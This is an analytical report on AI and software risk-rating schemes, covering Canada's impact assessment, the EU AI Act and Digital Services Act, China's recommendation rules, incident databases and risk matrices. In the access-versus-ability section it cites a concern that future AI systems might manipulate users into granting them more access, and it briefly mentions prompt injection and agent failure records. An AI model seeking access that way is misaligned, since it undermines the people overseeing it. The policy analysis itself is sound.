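Even a well-chosen P measures power, not harm, so a platform that could persuade millions of people to get vaccinated would score highly. Hardt and colleagues see the measure as a way to identify situations that deserve a closer look, and say any conclusion about harm needs further argument.

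### What an outside assessor needs

An assessor can establish a lower bound on influence without the platform's code, its objective or a theory of its market. Powermeter needed only volunteers, a browser that accepts extensions, and a record of which position each person clicked. It didn't store people's searches or the websites they visited, so this kind of study can also protect privacy.

The changes can only be as large as volunteers will tolerate. The Commission's case included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. Powermeter could only hide or reorder what the search engine had sent to the browser, so it couldn't test a result that the engine had left out. An extension of this kind also doesn't reach people who use a phone app.

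The discrete display design needs no new experiment but does need records of scores and positions, which the platform usually holds. Measuring outcomes away from the platform, such as votes or purchases in shops, requires surveys or public records linked to individual users.

An upper bound is much harder to obtain, because it requires knowing that no permitted change would have a larger effect than those already tested. Outsiders can test a handful of changes, but the operator may have tested thousands, so its records would be the best place to look for a larger effect. Those records would still cover only the changes that someone thought to try.

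## How laws and public scoring schemes use these indicators

Public authorities mostly use simpler indicators than performative power. Some ask whether an official makes the final decision or whether anyone can reverse it, and others count how many people use a service each month. The choice of indicator determines which agencies and companies must examine their software.

### Canada's points system

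The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The requirement covers simple sets of rules as well as neural networks.

The assessment is a questionnaire in which riskier answers earn more points. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, has 65 questions about risk:

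| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The data questions, which cover matters such as personal information and security classification, can add slightly more to the score than the questions about what happens to people.

Another 41 questions cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy, and give a mitigation score of up to 77. If R is the raw risk score and M the mitigation score, then

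$$\text{final score} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \ge 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

The final score, expressed as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The duties listed below are those that applied in 2024. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

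| Level | Percentage | Typical effects | Who may decide | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | Reversible and brief | The software alone | None |
| II | 26–50 | Probably reversible, short-term | The software alone | None |
| III | 51–75 | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100 | Irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

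Levels II and III also require review by at least one qualified expert, and level IV requires at least two, unless the agency publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

The 15% deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision-maker. A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is level III. With enough safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the software may decide alone. An audit trail can help someone challenge a wrong decision, but it doesn't prevent the decision.

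### Thirty points for a benefits program

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rates a program that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. Officials have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives, about 300,000 times a year. The program predicts whether the recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change, while officers check a random sample by hand.

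The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, and its answers earned these points:

| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| The program uses personal data to help decide about the same people | 6 |
| It combines several sources of data | 4 |
| It connects to other computer systems | 4 |
| Security classification, and who controls and collected the data | 4 |
| It partly automates the decision | 2 |
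| Effects on people and the environment, including duration and reversibility | 7 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Service would suffer without the program | 2 |
| Total | 30 |

Data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. The department's mitigation score of 29 was too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30. This put the program at level I, with no expert review and no duty to notify claimants.

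The worst error would be to close the case of someone who was owed more money. The department answered that the program would have little or no effect on people's economic interests, which added one point. Employment and Social Development Canada had earlier assessed a similar program and estimated the median loss from such an error at $300 and the average at $900. It also said that about 10% of recalculations would change the benefit, and that the program identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. On those figures, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time.

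None of the risk questions asked how many cases the program would close. Wrongly closing 20 cases at an average loss of $900 would cost claimants $18,000, and wrongly closing 2,000 would cost them $1.8 million, but the department's answers would have earned 30 points either way. In its current guidance, the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, but reviewing a system more often doesn't itself raise its level.

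The earlier program scored only 27 points but was at level II, which required an expert review and a public notice. The two assessments used different versions of the questionnaire. Since the level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum, new questions can lower a system's level even if its points go up. Levels from different years are therefore not directly comparable.

Agencies also answer the questions themselves. The later assessment received four risk points because the program connects to other computer systems, and one mitigation point because the information stays in a closed system with no such connections. These answers seem to contradict each other. Someone who doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the fewest points, which lowers the rating. By contrast, the US military handbook starts from the assumption that software will fail.

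### The AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses instead of adding up points. A specialised system is high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, or if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

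Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must be intended for at least one of these purposes:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
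- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour.

Article 6(3) is a test of directness, like the one the CJEU applied to SCHUFA's credit scores. But the CJEU had evidence of what lenders did with the scores, whereas under the AI Act the developer decides before the sale whether the exemption applies. The developer must document its reasons but may not know how a busy caseworker will use the output. In the Canadian triage program, for example, the sorting decides the outcome for claimants whose cases the department closes, even though sorting cases for an officer sounds like preparation.

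The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. In *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke says the exemption could be narrower than many developers expect. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

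The duties will also start later than the original date of 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the Parliament and EU ministers moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Eleven criteria for adding to the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III. Article 7(2), whose first criteria appear in *Article 7 amendments to Annex III*, tells it what to consider. Several of the eleven criteria match the indicators in other rating schemes:

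| Indicator | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Reach and exposure | How widely people use the system, or probably will, and whether it could harm many of them |
| Directness | How autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override its decisions or recommendations |
| Dependence | Whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome |
| Vulnerability | Imbalances of power, knowledge, economic circumstances or age |
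| Reversibility | How easily someone can correct the outcome |
| Past harm | Harm that the system's use has already caused, or serious concerns about it |

The remaining criteria are the system's purpose, its data, its benefits, the protection existing law provides, and the severity of possible harm, which the Act combines with the number of people affected. The Act treats harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as not easily reversible, so a company can't argue that such harm matters less because someone could correct it later.

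This is one of the few schemes to include vulnerability, which permissions, directness and reach don't measure. But the criteria have no weights, so two officials could agree on every criterion and still disagree about the result.

Under Article 7(1) of the EU AI Act, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can't add a system for its reach alone, even if it has a billion users. If the system fits none of the areas, the Parliament and the Council would have to change the law.

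### The proposal to list recommender systems

Under the European Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023, the original law would have covered the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend other users' posts. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, justified this by the number of people on such platforms and the platforms' influence on online safety, public opinion and elections. The Parliament therefore relied on reach and influence, and didn't require the systems to control anything beyond recommendations.

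The final Act of 2024 has no such entry. It does list AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, which the Parliament had also wanted to add. That entry doesn't cover an ordinary feed ranker, because the ranker's intended purpose is to get clicks, even if it also changes some votes.

The Act doesn't explain why the negotiators dropped the proposal. Recital 118 notes that the Digital Services Act already subjects AI on very large platforms to a system of risk management. Avoiding duplication is a plausible reason for the omission, but the recital doesn't give it as the reason.

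A listing would have required the platforms to design their rankers for human oversight. In practice, people could have overseen the formula and its measured effects, but not every user's feed.

### A threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act of 2022 uses reach to decide which platforms have the strictest duties. They apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the Commission has designated them. For recommender systems, a designated service must:

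- explain the main factors that determine its recommendations, as all but the smallest platforms must
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling
- assess the serious risks of its service every year, including those from its recommender
- take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include changing the algorithm
- pay for an independent audit every year.

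The threshold measures reach only roughly, because someone who sees one post in a month counts as much as someone who watches for hours every day. Suppose 45 million people each visit a site for one minute a month, and 20 million each spend an hour a day on a video app. Only the site reaches the threshold, although people spend 800 times as much total time on the app in a 30-day month.

Once a platform has crossed the size threshold, it must consider how likely and how severe the risks are, including risks to elections, minors and mental health. It must also consider foreseeable harm, so the Commission can object to a poor assessment without first proving how many people the feed has hurt.

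### TikTok's feed

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes three sets of preliminary findings that the European Commission issued against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender. The Commission thought these could lead to compulsive use and that users could too easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

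The second set, in July, concerned the protection of minors. The third, on 6 November, concerned the recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends, which it considers potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed this "rabbit hole effect" nor done enough to reduce it.

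All three findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue, but it could take a long time. In an earlier case against X, more than a year passed between the preliminary findings and the formal ruling, according to Jacobs in *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*.

The findings don't establish how much harm the feed does. The experiment on X found no significant effect on life satisfaction, but an average across its users is weak evidence about a teenager who watches one video about body image after another. TikTok could test this by limiting repeated recommendations for a random group of users and comparing their wellbeing with other users' wellbeing.

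*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) points out that "addictive design" still has no precise definition, and argues that it arises from a combination of features, user data and algorithms. Rating only the ranker, the algorithm that selects which videos to suggest, could therefore miss part of the problem. For example, if a platform adds autoplay, the ranker's next suggestion plays unless the user stops it, whereas before the user had to choose it. This makes the ranker more direct even though its formula has not changed.

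### China's grades for recommendation services

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to internet information services that use algorithms to personalise or rank content, filter search results, generate content or allocate work such as deliveries. Article 23 tells regulators to grade the companies that provide these services by five factors:

- their influence on public opinion or capacity for social mobilisation, which means getting many people to act
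- the type of content
- the number of users
- the importance of the data
- the degree to which the service intervenes in users' behaviour.

The last factor is close to performative power because it concerns how much the service changes what people do. Combined with the number of users, it could distinguish a popular weather app from an equally popular video feed. But the rules don't specify how to measure intervention, how much weight each factor has or how many users are enough for a higher grade, so an outsider can't reproduce a grade as they could a Canadian score.

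Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms within ten working days of launch, submit a self-assessment and carry out a security assessment. All the companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations or choose an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

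The rules can cover a small service far below the EU's threshold if it has the capacity for social mobilisation. But they also require companies to promote "mainstream values", which suggests the government is concerned about political control as well as harm to users. A forum that helped residents organise a peaceful protest could get a high grade without hurting anyone, so the grade isn't simply an estimate of harm.

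### A benefits score, a grid controller and a video feed

The schemes cover very different systems. Take a program that scores people's eligibility for benefits, a controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, and a feed that chooses short videos:

| Scheme | Benefits score | Grid controller | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Covered, if a federal agency uses it | Not covered | Not covered |
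| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk only if it is AI and a safety component | Generally not high-risk |
| Digital Services Act | Not covered | Not covered | Strictest duties from 45 million users |
| China's 2022 rules | Generally not covered | Not covered | Covered and graded |

The AI Act handles the benefits score best. Annex III lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A score that evaluates someone's circumstances is also likely to involve profiling, in which case the agency can't avoid the rules by having an official approve each result. This is sensible because officials vary so much in how well they catch a program's errors. However, the Act doesn't take account of scale, so the system is high-risk whether it scores 200 applicants for a town or 2 million for a country.

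The grid controller is the hardest to classify. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it excludes a conventional PID controller but could cover one that learned to do the same job from data. A blackout would be just as dangerous in either case. Canada's directive covers software that follows simple rules, but only for administrative decisions, which don't include opening a circuit breaker.

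Even a learning controller may not be high-risk under the 2024 Act. Annex III covers "safety components" in the supply of electricity, which Recital 55 describes as parts that protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A program that disconnects an overheating transformer fits this description, but one that balances the grid may not, because the grid can't run without balancing. However, the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover the balancing program. Laws on electricity and cybersecurity may apply either way, but they would have to supply the test of control authority, because none of these four schemes measures how much power the controller can cut off, or how quickly.

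The result for the video feed depends mainly on the size of its audience. If two services used the same algorithm, one with 44 million monthly users in the EU would not have to assess or audit its risks in the same way as one with 46 million. The smaller service would still have to explain its recommendations, but no one would have to check whether they harmed its users' health.

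## Do these ratings track harm, and can access stand in for capability?

A regulator who starts by inspecting the highest-rated systems is assuming that they do more harm than the others. Testing that assumption requires knowing each system's rating, how much people use it and how much harm it has caused. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of data on harm, some of it sorted by how much a person was involved, but very little on use.

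### Counting incidents by human involvement

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has classified entries in the AI Incident Database. In an early round of about 100 incidents, two annotators independently recorded each system's autonomy. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the totals:

| Autonomy | What the person does | Incidents |
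|---|---|---|
| High | Nothing; the system carries out the action alone | 31 |
| Medium | Oversees an action that the system has decided on | 36 |
| Low | Decides and acts, using the system's advice | 14 |
| Unclear | Unknown | 10 |

A person was overseeing the action or making the decision in 50 of the 81 incidents with a clear level. Sixty-six incidents involved only software and 16 involved vehicles or mobile robots, so an inspector who looked only at vehicles and robots would have missed most of the incidents.

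These totals don't show that supervised systems are more dangerous than unsupervised ones. If n systems of one kind are in use, each causes r incidents a year on average, and a share q of those incidents reaches the database, then the number of new entries each year is

$$k = n \times r \times q$$

The annotators counted reported incidents (k), but a risk rating should track the rate of incidents per system (r). Suppose the 31 high-autonomy incidents came from 10,000 systems in one year and the 14 low-autonomy incidents came from 2,000. If both groups' incidents were equally likely to be reported, the rates would be 3.1 per 1,000 high-autonomy systems and 7 per 1,000 low-autonomy systems. If the system counts were swapped, the rates would be 15.5 and 1.4. Without a count of the systems in use, nobody can tell which pair of rates is closer to the truth.

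Reporting is also uneven. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the database relies on journalists and therefore overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents. The database also leaves out harms that don't happen as separate events. A feed that makes teenagers slightly unhappier each month would produce no entry, so the database can't be used to check whether permission-based ratings are too low for feeds.

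How researchers define human involvement also matters. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the large majority of reported incidents involve human-controlled systems, and the number involving fully autonomous systems has fallen every year since 2022. Autonomous systems may have become safer, or journalists may have reported fewer of their failures.

Records of general-purpose AI agents show how misleading raw figures can be. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected public reports of agent failures, including weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated without harming anyone. In 336 records, an agent based on generative AI had acted:

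| Autonomy | Records | Actual harm | Records from researchers' tests and disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

Harm seems to rise steeply with autonomy, but so does the share of records that come from real-world failures and attacks, which nearly always involve harm. In a separate check on all 487 of their records, Kumar and colleagues gave each autonomy level the same mix of sources, and the shares of records involving harm were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Some of these figures depend on only one or two records, so the check doesn't prove that autonomy makes no difference.

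Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities. She argues from cases and doesn't calculate a correlation. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people made errors for more than 19% of them, and the errors came to light only through a lawsuit. In Chicago, a gunshot detector worked largely as intended but roughly doubled how often police went out to suspected gunfire, which slowed their response to emergency calls.

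The first program could only calculate a number of hours, and the second could only raise an alert. These cases are good evidence that a system can do harm with little ability and little access. They don't show how strongly ability or access is related to harm in general, because simple systems may cause more incidents just by being more common.

### Would two assessors agree?

A rating is also less useful if it depends on who assigns it. Most of the available evidence comes from a related task, classifying past incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and which incidents were worst cases.

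In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers chose descriptive tags for five AI security incidents. The overlap between their tags averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. One disagreement was about how far an incident could generalise, which is close to what a risk assessor has to judge.

In CSET's early data, the annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents but rated only six as severe, although their definition of severe harm includes accidents that kill a small number of people. They therefore probably rated at least one fatal incident too low.

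*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) comes closer to testing risk ratings. A language model sorted 138 uses of AI on phones and wearable devices into the EU AI Act's risk classes. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand and agreed with 85% of the classifications.

Some of that agreement could be luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement to expect by chance, p_e:

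$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two assessors each rate 90% of systems as low-risk and the rest as high-risk. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the systems. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. Interpreting the 85% agreement in the study of phones and wearables therefore requires knowing how common each class was.

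People who have to apply the EU AI Act find some of its questions hard. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave employees of a large international company a web tool for classifying their own AI systems. Of the 67 people who used the final version, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. In an earlier trial, participants struggled with the term "safety component", on which the status of an electricity grid controller depends. Several also answered questions about prohibited uses by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although the questions were about its intended use. The study measured difficulty, so it doesn't show how often two people would put the same system in different classes.

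Assessors can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of risks in language-model applications with a ranking based on incidents. Agreement between the two, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises small differences in rank less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) first, but it came 12th in the incident data. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second. The experts may have been wrong, or they may have been thinking of attacks that victims rarely notice or report.

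### How a table can put risks in the wrong order

Some errors come from the rating format and would remain even if every assessor agreed. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined tables that combine a probability category with a severity category. He compared their ratings with expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity.

Take a simple matrix with cut-offs at a 50% chance of an accident each year and a loss of $50 million. A system is low-risk if it is below both cut-offs, medium if it is above one and high if it is above both. Three invented systems get these ratings:

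| System | Chance of an accident | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| B | 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| C | 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

System A has the lowest rating but four times the expected loss of either of the others. If a company could afford to fix only one system, following the table would save it an average of $3.5 million a year, compared with $7 million if it chose at random.

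The ranking fails here because the systems that have accidents more often have less severe ones. Cox showed that a risk matrix can be worse than random when probability and severity are negatively correlated. Safety engineering may well produce this pattern, because engineers put the most safeguards on the machines that could do the most damage.

Cox also proved that a top-category cell can't share an edge with a bottom-category cell, even if we require only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Suppose two such cells meet along a line where the probability is p and the severity runs from s₁ up to s₂. A risk just inside the top cell, near the lower end of the line, has an expected loss of about p × s₁. A risk just inside the bottom cell, near the upper end, has an expected loss of about p × s₂. Since s₂ is larger than s₁, the bottom cell contains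 a risk that is larger than one in the top cell.

In Williams and Yampolskiy's accident-risk table, no "catastrophic" cell touches a "low" one, so the table would pass this test if its rows and columns stood for numbers that could be multiplied. But neighbouring categories can still overlap in a table that passes, as the low and medium ratings do in the example. A finer grid would reduce the overlap without removing it. The objection applies less to the US military's software matrix because officials use it to decide how much checking a program needs. An official who used it to rank programs by danger could still get the order wrong.

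### The case for rating access alone

Even a perfect ranking by access would not settle whether an assessor can ignore ability. One practical advantage of access is that an inspector can check it before anyone switches the system on, by measuring how far a valve opens or reading a program's permissions, without a benchmark or a theory of how the program works. Another is that access limits expected harm. If M is the most harm a system could do with its access, its expected harm can't exceed M.

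Stix and colleagues apply a similar argument to advanced AI systems, whose abilities are especially hard to judge. They focus on loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene. They recommend keeping permissions to a minimum and asking whether the setting is high-stakes (critical infrastructure, for example), how a failure could spread to connected systems, and which actions each affordance makes possible. They add that a system could malfunction even if its developers had given it exactly the right goals.

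That last point also applies to specialised systems, since a relief valve protects a tank from excess pressure whether the cause is a faulty sensor, an error in the controller's code or an intruder. Limits on access should be even more dependable for these systems, because a pump controller can't manipulate its users into giving it more access, as Stix and colleagues fear future AI systems might.

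A limit on access is still only as reliable as the list of what the system can do with that access. A forgotten function in Knight Capital's order router, acting through an ordinary permission, caused a loss of more than $460 million.

### The same access with different ability

The maximum harm a system can cause doesn't show how often it will cause harm. Suppose two programs can pay bills of up to $5,000 from the same account, and each handles 10,000 bills a month. One makes an error in every 100 payments and the other in every 10,000. In a typical month, the first could waste up to $500,000 and the second up to $5,000, even though they have the same permissions.

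Greater ability can reduce the accidental harm a program causes while making deliberate harm easier. Two versions of a face-recognition program might use the same cameras and photographs, with one making far fewer mistakes. Hoffmann reports at least 11 incidents in the AI Incident Database in which faulty face recognition led to wrongful arrests, and the more accurate version should cause fewer of these. But a government that wanted to identify everyone at a protest would also find that version much more useful. A single score for overall ability would hide that the two risks move in opposite directions.

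An assessor who only wants to limit the damage from accidents can therefore use access in place of ability. Estimating how often accidents will happen, or what someone could deliberately do with the output, still requires assessing ability. Both cases fit Sharkey and colleagues' view that a system needs more auditing as either its access or its abilities grow.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are the clearest specialised counterexample. Scientists use them to predict how biological molecules behave or to propose new ones, for example in the search for medicines. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, says these tools can provide insights that once took years of experiments, but that people could also use them to develop new pathogens.

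Ratings based on access, directness and reach would all be low:

| Indicator | Typical design tool |
|---|---|
| Actuators | None |
| Permissions | Reads data and writes a file |
| Directness | Low, because a person must do laboratory work before anything happens |
| Reach | A small number of specialists |

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of these tools in 2025. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, describes its three criteria: how relevant a tool's capabilities are to misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can obtain it. The index doesn't name the tools that reached its final assessment, which avoids giving would-be attackers a list to choose from.

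The third criterion is people's access to the tool, whereas a permission-based rating measures the tool's access to other systems, which hardly matters here. If a developer put a powerful tool online for anyone to download, its availability would rise but its permissions would stay the same.

A defender of access ratings could reply that the tool harms nobody by itself. A person would still need materials, equipment and skill, and governments can restrict some of these. Such restrictions may be a good way to prevent harm, but they don't help an assessor decide which tools to examine. A spreadsheet and a design tool can both send a file to the same biologist in the same laboratory. A rating based on the steps between the software and the laboratory would therefore be the same for both, and an assessor could distinguish them only by judging what the files could contain.

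A high score on the index would show a potential for misuse, not that anyone had misused the tool or could easily do so. The scores also need updating as the tools improve. RAND has since started the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* to follow them.

### Staying below a threshold

A rating can also lose its accuracy once it has consequences, because operators may change what they report. For example, several French labour rules apply to companies with at least 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that an unusually large number of companies had just under 50 (*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, 2016).

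A software company could split a system in a similar way. Suppose two of its video apps use the same ranker, and each has 30 million monthly users in the EU. If each app counts as a separate service, neither reaches the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, although one change to the ranker would affect up to 60 million people.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies classify their own systems under the Act, which may make relabelling even easier. A company could describe a program that effectively rejects job applicants as one that prepares files for a recruiter. An inspector would find it hard to tell whether the mislabelling was deliberate, given how much trouble Schnitzer and colleagues' participants had with the Act's questions even in a research study.

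Disputes about how to count users have already reached the courts. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act, arguing that only about 30 million of its users counted because the law didn't cover goods that Zalando sold itself. In September 2025, the EU's General Court accepted the European Commission's figure of more than 83 million, since Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own goods. Zalando may have believed its own count, but the total can depend heavily on how a user is defined.

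Banking law offers one remedy. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, counting together all those a customer makes on the same day, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A software regulator could likewise count together all the services that share a ranker, or all the programs that contribute to one decision.

This would not help if the threshold itself were wrong. Khoo and colleagues make a related criticism of a proposal to add safeguards whenever an AI system crosses set levels of authority or autonomy. They argue that it is hard both to measure these properties and to choose the right levels.

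### When low-rated systems fail together

Adding systems together also matters for accidents. For example, 200,000 electric heaters might each use 5 kilowatts and have a controller with a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching the heater on by mistake on a given evening. If the faults are independent, about 200 heaters come on and use an extra 1 megawatt, which would hardly affect an electricity grid. But if one software update causes all the faults, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that every heater comes on at once and uses an extra 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces.

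The average extra demand is 1 megawatt in both cases, so even an accurate estimate of expected demand would not distinguish them. A separate rating for each controller would also be low in both cases.

Systems can also fail together without sharing any code, as they did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, described the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. That afternoon, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

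High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought many of the fund's contracts and began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The resales raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers. A program set to sell 9% of trading volume would sell 1,800 contracts a minute at a volume of 20,000 a minute, and 3,600 if traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume to 40,000.

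Share indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those moments earlier.

The causes are still disputed. The exchange that handled the futures disagreed that the fund's program had set off the crash. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his orders don't fully explain what happened.

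Someone who checked the fund's program by itself would have found an authorised seller with a fixed number of contracts to sell. To find the danger, they would have had to test it in a market where other programs reacted to its sales. Stix and colleagues advise looking for failures that spread between connected systems, which would have helped here, although a complete test would have required details of competitors' programs that no single firm had.

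An exchange can limit the combined effect without those details. During the crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices soon began to recover. US regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far in a few minutes, regardless of which programs caused the move.
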